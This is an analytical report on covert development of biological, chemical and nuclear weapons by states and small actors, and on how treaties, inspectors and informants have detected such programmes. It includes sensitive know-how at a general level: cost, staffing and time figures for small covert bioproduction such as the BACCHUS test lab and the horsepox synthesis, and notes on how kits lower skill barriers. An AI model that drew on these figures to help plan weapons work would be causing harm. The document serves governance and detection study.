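# Secret Development of Dangerous Technology by Small Actors and by States: Detection and Governance

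## What is secret dual-use development, and which rules apply to it?

Dual-use technology is knowledge, equipment or material that serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium. Governments and private individuals have both developed such technology in secret, on very different scales. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed about 65,000 people. In Reedley, California, a garden hose led a city code officer to an unlicensed private laboratory.

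### Terms

The American Chemical Society uses "dual-use" for chemicals that have both peaceful and prohibited purposes, and people who work on biology, nuclear energy and AI use the word in much the same way. The term describes the item rather than its owner, so possession alone proves little. A recent example is epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists began synthesising it in the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but gave up on it as a treatment because the safe dose was too hard to control. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded it was used to poison the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the chemical weapons treaty, replied in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic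 chemical, whatever its origin, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm.

In covert development, people hide the existence or purpose of their work from those entitled to oversee it. Hiding the purpose is often easier than hiding the facility. In *Biological Weapons in the 'Shadow War'*, Cross (2021), formerly the US intelligence community's deputy national officer for weapons of mass destruction, points out that most research for biological weapons is small in scale and fits easily inside a university or a drug company.

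A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as a building, a purchase, a power load or an employee who talks about the work. Signatures grow as the work expands. According to Cross, a biological weapons programme usually becomes visible once it reaches large-scale weaponisation, open testing or troop training, while the early stages are much harder to uncover.

Community oversight is informal or professional scrutiny by colleagues, funders, journals, hobby groups or neighbours. Unlike state inspectors, they mostly have no power to enter a room or seize a document, so they rely on noticing things, asking questions and sometimes telling someone.

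### The kinds of actor

A state programme is development that a government orders, funds or protects. A small actor is an individual, a small group, or a small firm or laboratory that works without government direction.

Meulenbelt and Nieuwenhuizen (2015), in their review *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons*, think it unlikely that one person could complete all the steps to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They expect a network, with separate people to lead, finance, supply and transport. They make an exception for insiders, who, unlike lone outsiders, can misuse access that an institution has legitimately given them. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and infected seventeen others, to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, attribute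 the quality of the material to Ivins's expertise and access.

Small groups make up most of the recorded cases with a violent aim. Ackerman and Jacome draw on a University of Maryland database of more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use such weapons. About 400 involved chemicals and 107 involved biological agents. Religious extremists account for 31 percent of the cases, ethno-nationalists for 22 percent, and lone actors or independent cells with idiosyncratic motives for 11 percent. Such a database includes only attempts that somebody noticed, and leaves out small firms or laboratories with no violent aim. A firm like this may hide its work to escape a regulator, save money or keep an idea from competitors, and still put its neighbours at risk.

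Several cases fall between state and small actor:

- **Front companies.** A government can buy equipment or run a laboratory through a firm that looks private.
- **State-funded scientists.** The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a government laboratory and sold nuclear technology abroad through a network of private suppliers. How much Khan's government knew is still in dispute.
- **Armed groups that hold territory.** Islamic State (also ISIL) set about a formal chemical weapons programme from 2014, when it was fighting for territory on a regional scale and could seize or buy military hardware. OPCW investigators have issued five reports that name the users of chemical weapons in Syria. As OPCW (2026) notes in an annual paper on counter-terrorism, four name the Syrian armed forces and one names ISIL.

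These cases make it hard to compare efforts by small actors and by states, because a case can look small on one measure and large on another. Ivins was one person, but the American state had paid for his laboratory, training and security clearance, which the cost of the letters doesn't include. ISIL had no recognised government, but it had land, revenue and captured equipment, so its record is a poor guide to what a dozen people could do in a rented building.

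State programmes can also be small. Cross expects present-day state interest in biological weapons to centre on assassination and sabotage, which need only small, covert programmes. Such a programme might leave no more trace than a private laboratory, but it would have a government's money and protection.

### The treaties

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | 189 member states | No inspectorate; a state may complain to the UN Security Council |
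| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | 193 member states | OPCW inspectors |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Member states, with full safeguards only for those without nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All states | A UN committee that examines how states implement it |
| National criminal law | People, and usually companies | Police and courts |
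| National research rules | Often only institutions that take public money or hold listed materials | Funders, regulators, local safety committees |

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*, they must also take any national measures needed to prevent anyone on their territory from doing any of these things. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate. The convention has no inspectorate, and although negotiators spent the later 1990s on a protocol to add verification, the talks halted in 2001.

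Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group whose remit includes compliance and verification. By 18 August 2026, delegates had formally agreed 90.6 percent of the text of its final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the talks. That figure somewhat overstates their progress, because the group works by consensus, agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the whole fails, and the chair had set aside some of the most divisive topics for later. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states remained far apart on controls over transfers of biological material and technology. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Even if the talks succeeded completely, the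 convention would have new advisory bodies well before it had inspectors.

Even so, CBW Events does not regard the convention as a failure. Biological weapons have not spread in the way many observers feared half a century ago, and CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit. Its share is hard to settle because, without inspections, nobody has a reliable count of the programmes that exist.

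Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW, and 130 of those were at ordinary chemical plants that make none of the chemicals on the treaty's control lists. The inspection system relies on what governments declare. OPCW guidance for legislators says that national law must require people and companies to report what their government needs for its declaration, and the UK Government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes a national return that draws on industry, universities and government bodies. The system therefore covers private firms, but mainly large ones, because routine inspection for most classes of chemical begins only above a set yearly quantity. Singapore Customs gives this quantity as 200 tonnes for chemicals on the least restrictive list.

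A member state that suspects another can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any location, but as of 2021 no state had done so. The OPCW's staff generally cannot investigate suspected violations without being asked. In March 2026 the director-general told member states, regarding allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, that the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

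A government can hide part of a chemical weapons programme for years by making a false declaration, as Syria did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. OPCW staff then spent more than eleven years trying to resolve gaps in the declaration. By March 2026 they had resolved 7 of 26 outstanding issues, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Much of the recent progress came after the government fell in December 2024 and its successors let the inspectors in. The inspectors had long known that the declaration was incomplete, but without the government's cooperation they could do little more than keep reporting it.

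Nuclear safeguards also combine declarations with inspections. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then check these declarations against their own measurements and evidence from seals and cameras. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access beyond declared facilities. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members accept safeguards only where they volunteer them, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. This method works better for nuclear material, which is scarce and can be weighed, than for biological agents such as bacteria, which can be destroyed in an afternoon and regrown from a tiny sample.

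### Private actors and the law

All three treaties bind governments. After 2001, when terrorism had become its main worry, the UN Security Council tried to close the resulting gap with *Resolution 1540* (2004). The resolution requires every state to outlaw the manufacture, acquisition, possession, development, transport, transfer or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by any non-state actor, along with attempts, assistance and financing. States must also secure related materials and control their export. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a government scientist who pursues a private venture counts as one, even while employed by the state.

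The resolution, however, binds that scientist only through the law it requires the state to pass. The Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way. Its Article VII (reproduced as *Article VII National Implementation Measures* on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website) requires each member to enact criminal penalties for people and companies on its territory, and for its own citizens wherever they are. In its counter-terrorism paper, the OPCW found that 131 of 193 members had reported legislation on all the basic points. Another 36 had reported partial laws, and 26 had either passed nothing or sent no information. So nearly a third of the members of the best-equipped weapons treaty have not shown that they could fully prosecute a private chemical weapons maker.

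Where the law exists, it treats small actors and states differently. The Australian Government's chemical weapons statute (1994) applies to Australian citizens even when they are abroad. It also binds the Crown (the state), but the Crown cannot be prosecuted for an offence. Individuals who break the ban risk prison, but responding to a state's violation is left to other governments.

Criminal law of this sort depends on purpose, which dual-use work leaves unclear. A person who grows a dangerous organism and says nothing hostile may have committed no weapons offence. Research rules are meant to catch risky work before anyone has to prove intent, but whether they apply often depends on who funds the work. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health writes the main safety guidelines for genetic engineering, and they bind institutions that take its funds for such research. A separate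 federal law requires anyone, public or private, who holds a pathogen or toxin on an official list to register. A privately funded company that holds nothing on the list can fall outside both, and then no federal biosafety reviewer has to see its experiments in advance.

This gap for privately funded work makes the definition of covert development hard to apply. Development is covert when it is hidden from someone entitled to inspect it, and in parts of the private sector nobody has that right. The weapons treaties also don't regulate two of the technologies discussed here, human embryo editing and AI model training, so the rules for both come from national law, where there is any, and from professional custom.

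### Comparing states with small actors

A ministry's programme and a private laboratory differ in their resources, in how easily they can be detected and in how others can respond to them. Resources include people, money, time and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from colleagues because written instructions don't convey it. A state can hire people with that skill, while a small actor must already have it or find someone who does.

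A programme with thousands of staff leaves more traces than one in a rented room, but outside observers have still raised many false alarms about states. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Twenty-three had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Cross also lists real programmes, large and small, that Western intelligence agencies failed to identify or describe correctly.

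Response covers action taken before and after a programme is discovered. In the same collection, Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue for a different strategy against each kind of actor. They would deny non-state groups materials, equipment and expertise, because these groups usually lack money and trained staff. They argue that states have too many resources for that to work, and would instead use transparency, penalties and better attribution (establishing who is responsible) to make a programme's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Cross is more doubtful about the strategy for states, and thinks current methods probably cannot deter them from small covert use.

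Yassif, Korol and Kane assume in their plan for small actors that somebody controls the materials and expertise. Where the law gives no official that job, the people best placed to notice are colleagues, suppliers, funders and neighbours. Their scrutiny could deter someone who expects them to catch the work or make it not worth doing. Or it might only bring in the authorities once the work is under way.

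## How much money, time and skill does each kind of actor need?

The resources a covert project needs depend on the technology as well as the actor. Any actor needs large industrial plants to make the material for a nuclear weapon, whereas a capable programmer can write malware at home. Chemical and biological weapons fall in between, and experts disagree most about what biological weapons require.

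### Franz's ratings

David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease research institute, made a rare side-by-side comparison of states and small groups in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Six Weapons Systems*. It is an appendix to the National Academy of Sciences' *Global Security Engagement* (2009), a study of American programmes to secure and destroy other countries' weapons. Franz rated each of six weapon types once for a state and once for a "substate" group. The table below shows his ratings for all but radiological weapons and conventional explosives.

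| Weapon | Actor | Barriers to development | Technical experts | Access to materials | Detectable signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | State | High | Few | Poor | Yes |
| Nuclear | Sub-state group | Very high | Very few | Very poor | Maybe |
| Biological | State | Moderate | Many | Good | Maybe |
| Biological | Sub-state group | Moderate | Very few | Poor | Maybe |
| Chemical | State | Low | Many | Very good | Yes |
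| Chemical | Sub-state group | Moderate | Few | Good | Maybe |
| Cyber | State | Low | Many | Universal | Maybe |
| Cyber | Sub-state group | Low | Some | Universal | Maybe |

"Technical experts" seems to mean the number of experts an actor could call on. If so, states and small groups differ most in biology, where a state has many experts and a small group has very few. Franz rated the overall barriers to biological weapons as moderate for both, but separately listed technical capability as a limitation only for the group. States and small groups both have trouble getting materials for nuclear work. In cyber, a small group has almost everything a state has.

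These ratings are one expert's judgements. Franz gave a verbal scale for each row, but no cases, measurements or definition of a "high" barrier. The table puts a militia with thousands of fighters in the same column as a cell of four. The committee behind the volume worked from official briefings and public documents, and agreed with the Department of Defense to leave out the role of the intelligence agencies. This omission makes the signature ratings particularly hard to check, because those agencies hold much of the evidence on what they can detect.

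The ratings are also old. Franz made them before the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 appeared in 2012, before a Canadian team rebuilt an extinct virus in 2016, and before Islamic State's chemical attacks. *Small Groups, Big Weapons* (Hummel and Burpo, 2020), a study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, puts the number of those attacks at 76 between 2014 and 2017. The biological and chemical rows for small groups are therefore probably the most outdated. The nuclear row is the least outdated, because nobody has found an easy source of the material. Franz did not rate gene editing or AI.

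*Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) collects rough cost estimates for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a simple plant for biological agents would cost $10 million, a nerve agent plant tens of millions, and a plant for fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon) hundreds of millions. A whole programme costs more than the plant alone. In 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iraq's biological programme had cost $100–200 million, and that a less redundant version could have cost under $100 million.

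Koblentz calls some of these comparisons crude. In them, the biological plant costs less than the chemical one, but Franz thought a state would find biological weapons harder to develop than chemical ones. If both are right, cost is a poor guide to difficulty in biology, because the hard part is finding people who can do the work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear bomb using only published sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released the surviving records.

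David Dobson and David Pipkorn had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the team finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They believed the weapon would work without a test explosion. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. The physicists admitted that they could have finished a simpler design much sooner, but they chose the harder one because it interested them more.

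The three designers never built anything, and their plans assumed a supply of plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that producing it would require a plant costing $60 million, which is more than half a billion dollars at today's prices, and about $10 million a year in running costs, including wages for several hundred people. The plant would have made enough plutonium for five to ten weapons a year. Supplying the material would therefore have taken more than a hundred times as many people as designing the weapon.

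Frank suggested at a briefing that not just any three physicists could have succeeded in the experiment, since Livermore hired selectively and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had salaries, a good technical library and the laboratory's computers, and they did not need to hide from the police. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, thought decades later that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

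### BACCHUS

In the late 1990s the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons proliferation, ran a project called BACCHUS to learn what a small secret biological weapons laboratory would look like from outside. It built one at the Nevada Test Site, the former nuclear testing ground, and surrounded it with sensors.

The staff were a small group of microbiologists and engineers with experience common in the drug and pesticide industries. None was a germ warfare specialist. Lowy (2001) reported in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* that they bought their equipment commercially, spent about $1.6 million and produced significant quantities of harmless bacteria within weeks. *Nevada Test Site*, a page by the defence information service GlobalSecurity.org, puts the cost nearer $1 million and describes two trial runs, in 1999 and 2000.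 A small company or a wealthy individual could afford either sum, which is around 1 percent of the estimate for Iraq's programme.

The team worked only with a harmless substitute for anthrax, despite the headline on Lowy's article, and did not turn it into a weapon or try to spread it. Jay Davis, who had headed the agency, said officials stopped short of a finished weapon to avoid breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. He also said that "the real question is not the amount" but how well an attacker could disperse it, which BACCHUS did not test. The project's cost therefore covers only production.

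It is less clear what the sensors found. Lowy reported that the laboratory had no significant signature, and quoted Craig Smith, an infectious disease specialist, who said it was "pretty easy to hide something" of this kind. But according to GlobalSecurity.org, the public does not know whether the sensors detected the work. The Pentagon has not published data that would settle the question.

The setting also limits what the test can show about detection. The BACCHUS laboratory stood in a closed, guarded area in Nevada, with no landlord, neighbours or passers-by. The test could therefore assess instruments, but not whether people in a community would notice a clue like the garden hose that led to the discovery of the Reedley laboratory.

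The project did show how easily a state can keep work from its own leaders. Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed the laboratory in the *New York Times* in September 2001, in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. Officials told them that the Pentagon had never reported the laboratory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on it or on related secret projects.

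### The horsepox synthesis

Horsepox is an extinct relative of smallpox that does not threaten people. David Evans, a virologist, and Ryan Noyce recreated it at a Canadian university for a company that wanted to develop a vaccine. They finished by the summer of 2016, and the news became public in 2017. They told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee that the work took six months and cost $100,000, according to Berger (2024) in *Policy Case Study*.

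The $100,000 paid for DNA from a commercial supplier, according to Michigan Public (2018), and not for the whole project. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* gives the cost as about $100,000 "plus labor". Neither figure includes the laboratory or the years Evans had spent learning to work with this family of viruses, and a newcomer would need both.

A WHO report said the method needed no exceptional knowledge, money or time. But according to Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, Evans told a reporter that it "takes a tremendous amount of technical skill". Both had reasons to lean the way they did, since WHO was warning governments about smallpox and Evans was defending a controversial experiment. Nobody has tested how much skill the work takes by asking less experienced people to repeat it, and such a test would be hard to justify.

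Evans and Noyce worked lawfully and in the open. Seth Lederman, who ran the company, said the team had followed the applicable Canadian regulations. We can therefore learn little from the synthesis about what a group could do in hiding, and nothing about making a weapon, which was never the aim. It did show that two skilled people with an ordinary research budget could recreate a virus that no longer existed in nature. A biotechnology firm later made another virus related to smallpox, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) ran a headline complaining that nobody seemed to care.

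### Tacit knowledge

All three projects used trained specialists, so they don't show what untrained people could do with the same money. The main reason to expect a different result is that untrained people would lack tacit knowledge. The fullest study of tacit knowledge in weapons work is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former members of the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book at length.

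Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, explains that the book divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually notice it only when working beside someone else. For example, a scientist may adjust a standard procedure without writing the change down. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and a learner acquires it only through long collaboration. Egert cites a controversial influenza experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The team's published account ran to eight pages, which could not hold everything the scientists and technicians had learned.

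Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biology depends on such skill more than nuclear physics does. Uranium and plutonium behave predictably, whereas living organisms change and react to handling. The American and Soviet bioweapons programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work to a new site, even though they had all the documents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble on a much smaller scale. An earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), concluded that even a programme with the right information and the right experts could fail.

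Livermore's managers had worried about the same thing. They made the Nth Country physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, in case a supervisor's expression revealed that they were on the right track. Frank, introducing the results to officials, recalled a common post-war belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, and argued that understanding was much harder to pass on. Yet the three physicists succeeded without help from anyone who had designed a bomb. They never had to machine a part or handle plutonium, but their success counts against a strong version of the argument, at least for design, which is the part of weapons work that published science covers best.

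The book's evidence has limits too. Its five cases (the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo) all began before modern synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material to order. The four states also wanted military weapons that worked reliably, whereas someone who wanted to poison one person or frighten a city could succeed with much less.

### Why secrecy slows the work

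Secrecy makes a shortage of skill worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that intangible obstacles hinder covert programmes more because secrecy restricts the flow of knowledge. Managers divide staff into compartments, so a person with a problem may never meet the colleague who has already solved it. Staff cannot discuss failed experiments at conferences or ask outside specialists for advice. Recruiters cannot advertise, and candidates who turn them down still learn that some kind of project exists.

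Secrecy mostly makes state programmes wasteful. Under the secrecy, rigid planning and political interference of the Soviet biological programme, staff concentrated on following the "correct" procedure and sometimes faked results. In the same set of reviews, Lynn Eden points to research on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists gave their dictators unrealistic accounts of progress. Koblentz adds that secrecy weakens civilian control over biological programmes, and the White House's ignorance of BACCHUS fits that pattern. But a state can afford the waste, and the Soviet Union still produced biological agents by the ton.

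Secrecy is harder for a small group to manage than for a state. Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma*, used terrorist groups' internal documents to study how their leaders control members. According to a Modern War Institute podcast episode with Shapiro, also titled *The Terrorist’s Dilemma*, leaders have to trade security against command and control. Members may waste money or pursue their own aims if leaders don't ask for reports, accounts and receipts, but these records are evidence that a government can seize.

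Shapiro writes about violent organisations in general, but the problem should be worse in a weapons project, where the leader often cannot judge the scientist's work. Such a leader must either trust the scientist or let a second expert into the secret. A pair like Evans and Noyce would largely avoid this problem, because two people working at one bench don't need to compartmentalise their work or write reports. Secrecy is therefore likely to hinder medium-sized groups most, because they have enough members to need management but too little money to absorb mistakes. The few very small teams that already have the necessary skill avoid most of these difficulties.

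### Kits, contractors and automation

Hummel and Burpo, both US Army officers with scientific training, argued in April 2020 that the need for skill was falling because companies were turning advanced laboratory techniques into commercial products. They predicted that within five to ten years, between 2025 and 2030, an undergraduate with minimal laboratory experience would probably be able to develop a biological agent with purchased kits. They also expected new technology to reduce the number of people a plot needs, so a small actor might not need to build a network and the police would have fewer members to find.

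Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, reaches a similar view in *Small-Scale Chemical and Biological Production*, written for the London defence institute RUSI. He found that attacks on the scale of an assassination need so little money, space and labour that people can easily conceal the preparations. Automation and other technical advances make concealment even easier.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the idea that machines steadily replace skill. She argues that a new instrument still needs a user who can tell when it has gone wrong, and that the same equipment produces different results for different users. The book does not discuss CRISPR, however, and Eden asks whether its argument will hold for such tools. She suggests studying how often the new methods fail and what kind of knowledge is needed to correct the failures. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*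 recommends the book but doubts its optimistic view that the barriers will remain as biotechnology advances.

The horsepox work partly supports both sides. Evans and Noyce paid a company to do one difficult step, which supports Hummel and Burpo, but Evans insisted that the rest was hard. Kits and contractors probably remove the need for skill in particular steps, but not the need for someone who can join the steps together and recognise a failure. AI models might supply some of that judgement, and researchers have begun to measure how much. Hummel and Burpo made a forecast and did not run a trial, and their own data show that non-state groups' attacks with such weapons had been small compared with their conventional attacks.

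A small actor that relies on contractors needs fewer experts of its own but is easier to detect, because more outsiders have a chance to notice the project. A contract laboratory or DNA supplier has the customer's name, order and payment, and its staff may ask what the order is for. Using an automated machine in a private room has the opposite effect on detection, because the actor avoids that exposure after buying it.

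### What a small group can reach

Building nuclear weapons still requires a state's resources. Hummel and Burpo call acquiring nuclear material a "nearly insurmountable" obstacle and consider 3D-printing the enrichment equipment impractical. A small group could obtain the material only by stealing or buying it from a stock that a state had already made. Many states would struggle too. Zanders (2004), in *A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC*, points out that limits in industry, education and science prevent smaller powers from developing some weapons alone, so they have to import technology. Their foreign orders can then help others detect the weapons program.

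A small group can make chemical weapons in small quantities, and several have. Large stockpiles are harder to produce because a nerve agent plant costs tens of millions of dollars and is difficult to disguise. Islamic State's chemical attacks fall between the two in scale, but few groups have its territory or income.

The line is least certain in biology. The BACCHUS team showed that a few trained people with between $1 million and $2 million could grow bacteria in quantity, and Evans and Noyce showed that two specialists could recreate a virus. But no such test has covered every step from an organism to a weapon that could cause mass casualties, and the history of state programmes suggests that most groups would fail at one of them. Zanders concluded that acquiring biological weapons is "neither easy, automatic nor inevitable", for states or for anyone else. The people most likely to succeed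 are those who already have the training and access, such as the insider whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

Some harmful work requires no weapon. A capable individual can attack computer networks with widely available tools. Gene editing requires a competent laboratory and, for work on human embryos, access to a fertility clinic, but it does not require a government. An accidental pathogen release takes even less, since a badly run laboratory can cause one even if nobody there has mastered the science.

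## What has given secret state programmes away?

Secret state programmes have come to light through defectors, accidents, purchases, overhead images and inspections. The Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes and Syria's hidden nuclear reactor show how much each source revealed and how late it did so.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in 1928. In 1971 its leaders secretly ordered a much larger programme, and a year later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation founded in 1973. Another 15,000 worked for a directorate of the defence ministry, and about 10,000 worked for the agriculture ministry on diseases of crops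 and livestock.

These figures rely heavily on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, but Western visitors later found that a plant in Kazakhstan had a very large capacity.

Biopreparat's cover story worked because it was partly true. Many of its sites also made medicines and veterinary products and sold them at home and abroad. Managers revealed the real purpose to scientists in four stages. Most recruits took what looked like ordinary research jobs and noticed only odd rules, such as a ban on talking to the laboratory next door. Managers told those cleared to the second level that their work was a defence against an aggressive American programme. At the third level, scientists learned they were helping to make weapons, and at the fourth they received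 details of particular weapons and some of the links between them. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

An ordinary employee who talked could have revealed little, and talking was dangerous. The KGB constantly spied on the staff, many of whom lived in closed cities that appeared on no map. Only a handful could travel abroad. Many of the staff objected privately, according to Smithson, but they had no free press or independent parliament to turn to.

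In April 1979, staff at a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a ventilation filter, and anthrax escaped, killing dozens of people downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but within a year the US Defense Intelligence Agency had a fairly good account from four Soviet informants. The most useful was a physician who had spoken with doctors treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit infection through food or the skin. The authorities had also moved the patients to a military hospital, barred mourners from the funerals and resurfaced much of the laboratory's grounds, none of which made sense as a response to bad meat. The US government publicly questioned the meat explanation in 1982.

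The outbreak exposed one laboratory but little of the network behind it. By the mid-1980s American analysts had identified at least seven military facilities and believed that Soviet scientists were trying to alter pathogens genetically. The analysts were broadly right, but few people believed them. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, recalled that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence. British and American officials also tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

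Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, 18 years after the secret decree and 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. After hearing his account, British and American agencies doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet biological warfare facilities, according to Koblentz. British and American experts then visited seven sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994. Soviet staff had rehearsed cover stories and hidden whatever they could move, but the visitors still saw test chambers for explosives and more safety containment than the stated work required. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in January 1992.

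A larger staff means more people who might talk, but the Soviet state could stop almost all of the programme's 65,000 staff from leaving the country or speaking to a journalist, so the programme's size did not expose it. A government that allowed both would probably have found it much harder to keep so many people quiet.

### Iraq's biological programme

Iraq restarted its biological weapons effort in 1983. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it, under a handful of officials close to Saddam Hussein. In 1988 Iraq quickly built Al Hakam, a dedicated production plant in the desert south of Baghdad. The trade ministry bought much of the equipment abroad under cover stories. In one purchase, a British company sold Iraq's health ministry 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria.

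Israeli and American agencies were warning of an Iraqi biological weapons programme by the late 1980s, and in 1989 they identified a research site at Salman Pak. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States knew enough to vaccinate some of its troops against Iraq's main agents, but it knew far less about where the work took place. One expert who had seen the intelligence told Smithson it was "based more on probabilities than evidence".

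The coalition's bombing campaign in effect tested that intelligence, because suspected weapons sites were high-priority targets. Analysts chose biological weapons targets by looking for multiple fences, guard towers, air defences and large air-handling systems. UN inspectors later established what each site had been used for.

| Site | Before and during the war | What inspectors established |
|---|---|---|
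| Al Hakam | Not identified, not bombed | The main production plant |
| Al Daura | Known as a civilian vaccine plant, not bombed | Switched to weapons work in 1990 |
| Salman Pak | Bombed | A research centre, as analysts thought |
| Al Taji | Bombed | Part of the programme, as analysts thought |
| Al Muthanna | Bombed as a chemical weapons plant | Also did biological work |
| Al Kindi and Al Latifayah | Listed as biological production sites | Did not produce biological agents |
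| Infant milk plant at Abu Ghraib | Destroyed | No part in the programme |
| 19 storage bunkers | Bombed | The biological weapons were elsewhere |

Analysts understandably passed over Al Daura, which had little visible security. Their failure to spot Al Hakam is harder to explain, because it was isolated and well guarded, and its layout copied that of Al Muthanna, Iraq's best-known chemical weapons plant.

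After the war, the UN Security Council sent inspectors from the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq had by then begun destroying its biological weapons and hiding the evidence that it had made them. It presented Al Hakam as a factory for pesticide and animal feed, and required scientists to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed the truth. Some inspectors realised on the first biological inspection that the Iraqis were lying, but they needed proof. They compared what Iraq had imported with what it said it needed. The growth media gave them a strong lead, because Iraq could not explain how its hospitals would have used so much.

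In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq disclosed more about the weapons themselves. Koblentz counts Kamel among the defectors who provided the most important breakthroughs, while Smithson credits the inspectors. The dates support Smithson on how the programme's existence was revealed, since Iraq had admitted producing the agents before Kamel defected.

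The inspectors needed four years, even with advantages that nobody enforcing an ordinary treaty would have. Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council had given the inspectors exceptional powers, and the United States supplied them with satellite images and photographs from U-2 spy planes.

### Syria's hidden reactor

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later concluded that it was very likely a nuclear reactor under construction, which Syria should have declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the bombing, and that they also named three other suspected facilities. The known project, with one main building and a few possible supporting sites, was tiny compared with the Soviet programme.

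Syria's purchases helped investigators after the fact. Between 2002 and 2006, its atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can serve as radiation shielding. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals but offered no evidence, and the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The buyers also stopped the remaining deliveries after the building was destroyed, which would have been no reason to halt a hospital project.

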